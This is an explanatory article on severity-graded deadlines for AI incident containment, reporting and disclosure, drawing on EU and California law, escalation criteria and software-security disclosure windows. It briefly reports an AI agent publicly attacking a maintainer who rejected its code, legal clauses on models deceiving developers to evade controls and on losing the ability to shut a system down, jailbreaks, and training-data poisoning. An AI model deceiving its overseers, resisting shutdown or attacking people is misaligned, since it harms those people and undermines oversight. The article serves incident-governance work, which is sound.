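# Response timelines for AI incidents, graded by severity

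## What counts as an AI incident, and which clocks does it start?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Examples include a driving system striking a cyclist, a chatbot giving a patient a dangerous dose, and a swindler using a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account. Someone then has to stop the harm, fix its cause, and inform the authorities and the public, and a law or company policy may set a deadline for each task. Response timelines graded by severity set shorter deadlines as the harm gets worse or harder to undo. Software security and drug safety have long had such deadlines, but they are new for AI, and the people drafting them have not settled what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*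 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators and databases were still using inconsistent definitions.

### Harm, near harm and flaws

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the word "incident" only for harm that has occurred. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Misuse counts as use, so fraud committed with a properly working AI tool is still an AI incident.

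The AI Incident Database, a public archive maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a broader definition. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The harm need only be "alleged" because the editors record what public sources assert without judging whether it is true.

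A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses separately as AI hazards, a category that covers anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Atherton and McGregor count them as incidents only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a case of near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

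A flaw is broader and need not involve any event. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for conditions or behaviours that let a system breach a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A jailbreak is an input that exposes one kind of flaw by getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests. When a researcher finds and reports a jailbreak, the developer has a flaw to fix but, on most definitions, no incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives a similar example from driving. Small changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system, but the database treats this as an "issue" until someone exploits it on a road.

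Jailbreaks are also hard to classify as either a security or a safety problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes security work as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety work as protecting outsiders from the AI system. A jailbreak is an attack on the system, but it may hurt third parties who never used the system.

The choice of definition decides what can have a deadline at all, since a legal clock needs an event to start it. Take a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine:

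| What happens | OECD definition | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A user takes the dose and falls ill | Incident | Incident |
| A user is about to take it and a pharmacist steps in | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
| The user ignores the advice | Hazard | Usually an issue or a product error |
| A researcher extracts the advice with a jailbreak and reports it | Hazard | Issue |

A law that draws the line where the OECD does sets a deadline only for the top row. The European Union does roughly this. *Article 73* of the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which are in essence realised harms above a certain gravity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds that the Act neither defines a plain "incident" nor requires anyone to report one. California's law covers one kind of event before anyone is hurt, in which a model deceives its developer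 to get round controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that a clause of this sort determines whether a pre-harm event is reportable at all. Most of the world has no statutory deadline specific to AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the mandatory schemes in May 2026 and found them only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York.

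Other industries do count near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and banking, where the Basel II framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends only voluntary channels for most near misses, arguing that overly broad reporting duties produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The Forum is an industry body that represents companies a wider duty would bind: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

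The worry about volume is still fair for reports to authorities, but it does not apply to the developer's own repair work. A pharmacist who stops one patient does not protect the next, who may not ask a pharmacist. The flaw remains, just as it would if the first patient had fallen ill. So a near miss can reasonably start the clock for containment even where it does not start one for reporting.

### Who has to act, and the moments that "response time" runs together

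The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. If a hospital runs a company's chatbot for its patients, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer, though one firm can be both. EU law calls the developer the "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has a system built for it and markets it under its own name. The EU's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Atherton and McGregor use "deployer" more loosely, even for an attacker who operates a system to do harm, so a count of deployers in the database doesn't show how many organisations have legal duties.

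An incident passes through up to eight moments, and people use "response time" for the distance between almost any two of them:

- **Beginning:** the harmful event starts.
- **Detection:** someone notices a sign of it.
- **Awareness:** the law treats the organisation as knowing about it.
- **Triage:** staff decide whether the report is real, how bad it is and who must act by when.
- **Containment:** a quick measure stops further harm, often before anyone understands the cause.
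- **Notification:** the organisation tells an authority.
- **Remediation:** a lasting repair removes the cause.
- **Publication:** the public learns of it.

The order can change. A newspaper may publish before the developer has noticed anything, and a cautious team may switch a feature off before it has finished triage. Work on one clock can also delay work on another. Under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes, so some technical work may have to wait for notification.

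The start of an incident can be hard to date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, failing that, the date harm first occurred in an ongoing episode. If neither is known, editors use the date of a lawsuit or press report. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the database's convention, under which one harmful event or one continuous episode is one incident, and later investigations, lawsuits and recalls belong to it. This rule is sensible for counting incidents, but it leaves deadlines unclear. If a chatbot harms a second user a week after the first, the second harm may continue the old episode, whose clock is already running, or start a new incident with its own clock.

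Detecting incidents depends heavily on people outside the developer's monitoring team. Developers' automated monitoring includes filters that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews. But Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Evidence of an incident may also be split among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on the model, none of whom sees all of it. When harm is spread thinly over many people, it may be discovered only when they complain.

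Article 73 counts its maximum reporting periods from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" of the serious incident, but it does not define becoming aware. The European Commission's draft would have deployers inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. Providers would hear sooner, but the draft does not settle whose awareness starts the clock.

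Public records preserve little of this sequence. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 criteria for use across countries. The only date among them is the "date of first known occurrence", which is optional. From completed forms, an authority could tell roughly when incidents began but not how quickly anyone responded.

### Sharing, reporting and response

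The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often treat as one: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, such as a new jailbreak technique or the habits of a group of attackers. It depends on trust, and no particular event triggers it. The Forum's members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority, and it usually goes one way, from company to government. A defined event triggers it and starts a fixed reporting window. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting its effects and recovering from it. It happens in real time, under pressure, mostly inside the affected company.

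Of the eight moments, response covers triage, containment and remediation, and reporting covers notification. Sharing has no fixed place in the sequence because it can happen before, during or after it. Publication belongs to none of the three, so it would need its own deadline. The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. This matters when a law's only deadline is for notification, because a company can meet it while the harmful feature is still running.

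### A worked example

Suppose a company both develops and operates a chatbot, and the chatbot starts recommending a dangerous dose of a common medicine.

| Day | What happens | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chatbot first gives the advice; a user follows it and falls ill | Beginning |
| 12 | An employee reads a complaint and notices the problem | Detection, and here also awareness |
| 13 | Staff judge the incident serious and block answers about doses | Triage and containment |
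| 20 | The company reports to the authority | Notification |
| 40 | A corrected model replaces the faulty one | Remediation |
| 60 | The company publishes an account | Publication |

If the limit is 15 days from awareness, the general outer limit in Article 73 for high-risk systems, the company has until day 27 to report, because it became aware on day 12. It reports on day 20, a week before the deadline but 20 days after the harm began. The company could truthfully give its response time as one day (detection to containment), eight days (awareness to notification) or 28 days (detection to remediation). A journalist who counted from the first injury to the published account could just as truthfully say 60 days.

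Users were exposed to the advice for 13 days, and nobody at the company knew about it for the first 12. No deadline that runs from awareness could have shortened that period. If the limit had been seven days, the report would have been a day late, and the exposure would have lasted just as long. Faster containment could have saved at most one day, so only earlier detection would have done much for the users.

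The 15 days are also a maximum. Article 73 requires the provider to report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the staff had reached that point by day 13, an authority might well ask why they took another week to report.

In a variation of this example, a hospital is the deployer and offers the chatbot to its patients. It notices the bad advice on day 4 and writes to the company on day 5, within the draft guidance's 24 hours. An employee first reads the message on day 12, and everything else happens as before. If the count starts when the hospital notices the bad advice, the limit is day 19 and the report is late. If it starts when the message arrives, the limit is day 20 and the company reports on the last permitted day. If it starts when an employee reads the message, the limit is still day 27.

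## How can severity and reversibility be turned into tiers?

A tier is a class of incidents that share the same deadlines and required actions. A company might require containment within an hour if its chatbot has injured someone, but allow a month if the chatbot has only been rude. To assign a tier, someone has to reduce several facts to one class: the kind of harm, its size, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. Software security has two established ways of doing this. One is to calculate a score and divide the range of scores into bands. The other is to answer a fixed series of questions that leads to an instruction.

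### Scores and decision trees

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard score for software flaws. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, an analyst rates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much an attack would damage confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (attackers alter data) and availability (the service stops running). A formula converts these ratings into one number for exploitability and one for impact. The base score is their sum, capped at 10. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 4.0 to 6.9 are medium.

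A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without a password or a careless user has an exploitability of 3.9. If an attack completely compromises confidentiality, integrity and availability, the impact is 5.9 and the total is 9.8. If the attack exposes all the data but does nothing else, the impact is 3.6 and the total is 7.5. A flaw that only crashes the service also scores 7.5, so a deadline tied to the score would be the same for both, even though an administrator can restart a crashed service and nobody can recall leaked medical records. Version 4.0, from 2023, added an optional label for how well a system recovers, but the label doesn't affect the score.

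Adding up ratings can also let a low rating on one factor cancel a high rating on another. The arithmetic is more exact than the judgements behind it. The analyst chooses between "none", "low" and "high", and the formula turns these into 0, 0.22 and 0.56, as if a high loss were always about two and a half times a low one. Responders also need a separate rule to turn a score such as 7.5 into an action. FIRST warns that the basic score measures severity, not risk, but many organisations still use it to set repair deadlines.

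Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed in 2019 as an alternative. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses a version with four questions about a flaw: whether attackers are already exploiting it, whether they can automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control of the software, and how badly the organisation's mission and the public's well-being would suffer. Each of the 36 possible sets of answers leads to one of four instructions, from "track" (repair the flaw in the normal update cycle) to "act" (involve the leadership and repair it as soon as possible). A rating of "irreversible", the worst for public well-being, is enough to make the answer to the fourth question "high".

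The tree is coarse, though. If a team has forty flaws marked "act", the tree doesn't show which to repair first. Every extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths, so designers leave some factors out. Two organisations can also reach different instructions for the same flaw. This is deliberate, since they use the software differently, but it makes the result awkward for a regulator who wants one deadline for everybody. The tree also still depends on value judgements, which its designers made in advance.

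### A harm scale for AI

Either method needs a measure of harm, and CVSS measures harm to computer systems, not people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) grades real incidents on a five-level scale made for AI. The scale combines a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with measurable criteria from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks.

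| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | Little or no noticeable effect |
| 2 | Minor | Limited and easily put right |
| 3 | Substantial | Significant enough to need intervention |
| 4 | Severe | Serious and possibly lasting |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Widespread and possibly irreversible, including deaths or major infrastructure failure |

The analyst gives a separate level to each of ten categories, which include physical harm, financial loss, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. Unlike a sum, this prevents a clean record on privacy from offsetting a death. But the scale has no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues found that a flood of sexualised deepfakes and the psychological harm linked to chatbots each reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. The level 4 criteria also describe tangible losses, which don't include humiliation or emotional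 dependence.

The scale doesn't account for who is harmed, either, so a sexual deepfake of a child gets the same level as one of an adult. It was also designed for classifying incidents afterwards, when an analyst has time to decide whether something damaged "democratic norms". Even then, raters differ, and Gomez and colleagues cite a 20% disagreement rate between severity ratings by a language model and by humans.

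Permanence appears only near the top of the scale, where it makes a very bad harm worse. The scale has no tier for a harm that is modest but permanent.

### Why reversibility needs its own place

Severity measures how much is at stake in an incident. Reversibility is more relevant to setting a deadline because it determines how much of the harm caused by a delay can be undone. An extra day of investigation costs the company little more than the repair bill if it can repair everything later, but the losses from that day are permanent if it can repair nothing.

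A simple rule makes the difference visible. Let *p* be the chance that a report is real, *h* the harm per hour if it is, *r* the share of that harm that someone can later repair, and *c* the hourly cost of containment, such as lost sales and stranded users. Investigating for *T* hours with the system still running costs on average *p* × *h* × (1 − *r*) × *T* in permanent harm. Shutting it off for the same period costs *c* × *T*. The *T* cancels, so the company should contain before investigating if

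*p* × *h* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

In an example with invented figures, a report has a 10% chance of being real, a real incident would cause $2 million in harm an hour, and containment costs $100,000 an hour.

| | Share repairable (*r*) | Expected permanent harm per hour | Decision | Chance above which containment pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot leaks patients' records | 0.25 | $150,000 | Contain first | about 7% |
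| A billing agent overcharges customers | 0.9 | $20,000 | Investigate first | 50% |

The two reports are equally severe and equally credible. The last column comes from solving the rule for *p*. I think it is the more useful result for someone designing tiers, because it shows that a team should wait for less evidence when the harm is permanent. The company should shut off the leaking chatbot once there is a one-in-fourteen chance that the report about it is true, but it can leave the billing agent running until the chance that its report is true reaches one in two.

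The rule has several weaknesses. In the first hour, nobody knows *p*. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the expected permanent harm from the leak ranges from $15,000 to $300,000 an hour, and the low and high estimates lead to opposite decisions. For a catastrophic risk, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanent harm worth $1 billion an hour, the average is $100,000 an hour. That equals the cost of containment, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between containing and waiting. No team can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 using one report, and a society may reasonably refuse to treat a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of the average amount. Some harms, such as a sexual image of a child or a wrongful arrest, have no price.

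The rule also assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate, that containment works completely and that repair is free. If the harm spreads, early hours matter more than late ones. The company bears *c*, while other people bear most of *h*, so a company that counts only its own losses will contain the incident too late.

### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues built a decision tree for the related problem of deciding when an incident in one country needs an international response. They describe it in the workshop paper and in more detail in its companion, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. The tree has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed, though a company or national authority may still have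 a lot to do.

| Criterion | Question | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard; if unclear, keep it provisionally and gather evidence |
| 2 | Does a legal exclusion apply, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3 | Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
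| 5a, 5b | Is there harm in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Is harm crossing borders, or does containment need another country's help? | Escalate or alert, depending on the spread |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Did a near miss of level 4 or 5 expose a failure that other systems may share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

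The two papers differ on criterion 5b. In the companion paper's flowchart, level 4 harm alone is enough to escalate an incident. In the workshop paper's description, there must also be cross-border spread, so a catastrophe confined to one country would not be escalated under this criterion.

The team started from 27 candidate factors and dropped several that might seem obvious choices, including intent. Responders can rarely establish intent at triage, and they need to respond whether or not the incident was deliberate. The World Health Organization (WHO) takes the same approach to outbreaks, whose reporting does not depend on whether they are natural or deliberate.

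None of the outcomes has a deadline in hours. A developer could keep most of the questions and attach its own deadlines to the answers, but it would have to change criterion 7, under which permanent harm counts only if it affects another country.

### Four layers of reversibility

In the containment rule, *r* is a single number. Gomez and colleagues split reversibility into four questions because an organisation can recover in one respect but not in another.

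1. **Containment:** can anyone stop the process that is doing the harm? Responders can usually tell within hours.
2. **Control:** can the responsible organisation direct, change or shut down the system again? This takes days to weeks to establish.
3. **Technical state:** can engineers restore the model, its training data and the systems around it? This takes weeks to months.
4. **Society:** can institutions, markets and public trust return to where they were? The answer may take years.

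At each layer, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). It serves as 1 − *r* in the containment rule. If control is permanently lost, *D* is also 1 at every later layer. Recovery that is possible but too expensive to be practical counts as no recovery.

The companion paper's example is the Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, partly so that AI developers will train on them. An audit found ten leading chatbots repeating its stories 33% of the time. Developers can block individual sites, but new ones appear. No single organisation controls all the affected training pipelines. Removing the network's stories from the models would mean retraining them across the industry, and no one knows how to restore public trust in what chatbots say.

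Responders cannot know *D* on the first day, so the team has them use the worst value consistent with the first report and revise it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when an action has uncertain effects and may do permanent damage. Responders can later lower a grade that was too high, but if it was too low, they may already have lost the chance to act. If the repairable share in the earlier example might be anything from 0.25 to 0.9, the company should use 0.25 and contain the incident.

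The strict order of the layers is less convincing. Gomez and colleagues make each layer a precondition for the next, but a company can scrap a faulty model and compensate its victims without ever restoring the model. The layers also have no obvious place for an injured person, even though the companion paper treats death as the clearest case of irreversible harm.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

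Criterion 3 bypasses the severity scale. Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt:

- a model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained model, and so a working copy of it), and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained;
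- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

The model for this list is the WHO's International Health Regulations. A country must notify the WHO of any case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new human influenza, however few people are ill. A single case of smallpox harms few people, but countries must report it because of the greater harm that could follow if other countries hear about it late.

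Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify such a trigger: the time to intervene is short, severe and permanent harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. Waiting for proof fails because of the last condition. A developer may see a user extract instructions for a nerve agent but will not see the laboratory, and the police may find the laboratory without knowing about the conversation.

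These triggers also handle some of what the containment rule cannot. A team does not have to estimate how likely or how harmful a stolen model's future misuse would be while the thief is still copying it, because the theft itself is already a trigger. The list has to stay short to limit false alarms. It also has to be kept current, and recognising "expert-level help" still takes an expert.

### Ten incidents

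The team tested the tree on ten incidents. For each one, they asked what evidence would have been available at each point, then varied the facts to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state-linked group uses Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Harm assessed as a cluster |
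| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Harm assessed as a cluster |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
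| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI not treated as a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Pattern, spread and permanence |
| The Pravda network seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread and permanence |

The tree worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear role for AI. The near-miss criterion is useful for cases like Moltbook, where researchers took less than three minutes to reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. An attacker could have used the tokens to take over other people's agents. The researchers reported the security flaw, and the harm stayed at level 2 or 3 but could have reached 4 or 5.

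Several results fit the written criteria poorly. Espionage is not among the three immediate triggers, and Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, so it is unclear which trigger the campaign met. AI's role in the ricin plot was unknown, so criterion 1 should have kept the case open provisionally. The targeting systems were excluded as military, although the companion paper proposes no excluded fields. It acknowledges that this discarded what would have been the most severe of the ten cases.

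The papers also disagree about why the deepfake and psychological harm incidents were escalated. The workshop paper says both met the severity criterion once their cases were added together. The companion paper attributes both escalations to cross-border spread and calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for such harms. The companion paper's explanation fits the scores better, since neither incident reached level 4 in any category.

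Ten cases is a small sample, and the last two overlap. The people who designed the tree also did the grading, and they had no independent list of incidents that should have escalated. None of the ten clearly involved stolen weights, a developer losing control or confirmed help with a weapon, so the test provides little evidence about the immediate triggers, which would matter most.

### How incidents slip through

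Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four patterns in the design of existing rules.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier. Their main example is California's SB 53, which is slightly narrower than they report. They say a theft of model weights is reportable if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains two definitions, and the one that includes property damage belongs to the chapter protecting whistleblowers. The one that governs reports to the state requires "death or bodily injury". This strengthens their argument, because that clause would not oblige the developer to report a theft if the thieves used the stolen model only to empty bank accounts.

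Their other main quotation, from the clause on models that deceive their developer, is accurate in substance but omits the exception for tests designed to provoke the deception.

The second pattern is assessing each incident alone, so that many small harms with the same cause are never counted as one large harm. The third is a threshold that nobody can test in time. EU law counts certain infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but an engineer reading logs during an incident cannot decide whether one has occurred. Exact numbers are easier to test but can exclude widespread harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that caused 10,000 people documented psychological harm would fall below both thresholds. (For stolen weights and loss of control, a single injury is enough.) Gomez and colleagues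 prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

The fourth pattern is treating a continuing condition, which has no clear starting moment, as if it were an event.

### Small harms with a large sum

Criterion 4 addresses the second pattern by grouping incidents that share a technical cause (the same model or component) within about 30 days, a similar setting or group of users within 60, or the same behaviour in different models within 90. The Grok images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, show why this matters. Each image might rate level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rate them together at 4 or 5. A single developer can reliably match only technical causes, because the other two kinds of match require data from its competitors. And because the longest window is about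 90 days, a behaviour that harms one user every four months would never form a cluster.

Grouping does not help with the fourth pattern. If chatbots worsen some users' mental health every week, in every country, the harm is always spreading and crossing borders. Escalating it every time produces a permanent alarm that people will ignore, but they will miss the problem entirely if the decision tree never escalates it.

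The paper illustrates the scale with about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users, 0.07% of the total, who show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". But in its source, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the 0.07% covers only possible signs of psychosis or mania. A separate 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI gave no headcount, but Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the 0.07% to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed that month and got about 560,000. The same calculation for the 0.15% gives 1.2 million. Some people belong to both groups, so the combined total would be between 1.2 and 1.76 million, more than twice the paper's figure.

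These are also counts of people who showed signs of distress, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been unwell without it, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more real cases.

For harms like this, Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off when a rate changes abnormally. Banks already handle fraud this way, expecting some losses every day and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the proposal is to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set limits, such as a spike above the usual level or a sustained rise. Such an alarm might catch the kind of trend that Anthropic found through a one-off study of 1.5 million conversations, rather than continuous monitoring. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, but moderate and severe cases became more common between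 late 2024 and late 2025.

The alarm has to be based on a rate, because a count rises with use. If ChatGPT grew from 800 million to a billion weekly users and the share showing signs of psychosis or mania stayed at 0.07%, the number of such users would rise from 560,000 to 700,000 even though the product was no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure and harm separately and compare their trends. They call a problem escalating if both exposure and harm per exposure are rising, and mitigating if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. They don't classify a problem when the evidence doesn't establish a trend.

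Public data often cannot show precisely how many instances of harm occurred. In a case study of chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because three were composite reports covering many people.

Developers have better data, but their measurements change too. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because it keeps revising its definitions and tools. A new classifier could set off the alarm when harm hasn't increased, or hide a real increase, unless the company ran the old and new versions side by side for a while. An alarm based on change also misses harm that was already high when monitoring began, and it may never detect a slow enough rise. A fixed ceiling would cover both cases.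 The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to define in advance the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

Agreement on common categories could take years. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend starting with working definitions, even if imperfect. A developer can compare its current rate with its past rate without waiting for competitors to agree on the terms.

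## What do software security's disclosure windows show?

Most of the tiers described so far are proposals, but software security has used deadlines for more than two decades. Many of them cover flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. The best-known deadline is the disclosure window, the time a vendor has to fix a reported flaw before the finder may publish it.

### From private report to publication

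In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and the public later. For example, a researcher who discovers that a specially formatted message lets her take over an email server would tell the software's vendor before she tells the public.

1. **Private report:** she sends the vendor a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce the attack.
2. **Acknowledgement:** the vendor confirms that it has the report, reproduces the attack and rates the flaw.
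3. **Fix:** engineers write and test a patch.
4. **Embargo:** both sides keep the details secret during this work, and often for some weeks after the patch comes out so that users can install it.
5. **Publication:** the researcher, the vendor or both publish an advisory, usually with a CVE number, the identifier that security teams everywhere use for that flaw.

If a vendor doesn't answer a vulnerability report, the person who sent it can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor. They count the disclosure period from their first attempt at contact, so a vendor can't extend it by not replying. They usually show both parties a draft of the public notice one or two weeks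 before publishing it.

The embargo needs an end date because secrecy and publication both carry risks. While the flaw is secret, users don't know they need protection, and an attacker who finds it independently can exploit it freely. Publication can't be reversed, and although it warns users, it also shows other attackers how to exploit the flaw.

### The main deadlines

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 45 days before the centre discloses a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. This period balances the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if fixing the flaw would require changing an established technical standard.

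Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, allows more time. Under its *90+30 policy*, the vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and users then have 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details. A vendor that is nearly finished on day 90 can ask for up to 14 more days.

| Vendor releases the patch | Project Zero publishes | Time for users to install it |
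|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | 30 days |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | 30 days |
| Day 100, with grace | Day 120 | 20 days |
| Not by day 90, without grace | Day 90 | None |

A vendor that patches late therefore leaves its own customers less time to install the patch. If Project Zero finds that attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90, with a three-day grace period. Google justified the seven-day deadline in a 2013 post, quoted in The Verge Today's *Google to make critical zero day exploits public after 7 days*, by saying that attackers break into more computers each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched.

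Project Zero will also cut its 90-day window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Security Affairs' *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* quotes the team's 2021 plan to start with a period that most vendors could meet and then gradually lower it. The team planned to try 84 days in 2022, but the window was still 90 days in mid-2026.

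The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for the organisations that use the software. Its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, and federal civilian agencies must repair them on time. A 2021 directive gave agencies 14 days for newer flaws and six months for older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) by Tenable, which sells tools for managing such flaws.

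CISA replaced this scheme on 10 June 2026. Agencies now answer four yes-or-no questions: is the flaw in the catalogue, can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network, can attackers automate the attack, and would they gain total rather than partial control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 possible sets of answers, which lead to five outcomes.

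| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In the catalogue, public system, total control |
| 3 days | Not in the catalogue, but public system, automatable attack and total control |
| 14 days | In the catalogue, internal system, attack not automatable, partial control |
| 60 days | Not in the catalogue, public system, attack not automatable, partial control |
| Next major upgrade | Not in the catalogue, internal system, attack not automatable |

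Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA's guidance also divides the three days into hours. An agency should judge within two hours of a flaw's entry in the catalogue whether it needs the fastest response. It should save evidence and then apply critical patches within 24 hours, and finish a report on any break-in within 72. The evidence comes first because some of it exists only in a computer's memory and disappears when the machine shuts down. The AI Act's limits on altering a system before notifying the authorities address a similar problem.

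The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act adds deadlines for telling the authorities. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms, and they cover manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as apps and connected devices. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send:

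- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with any measures that users can take;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

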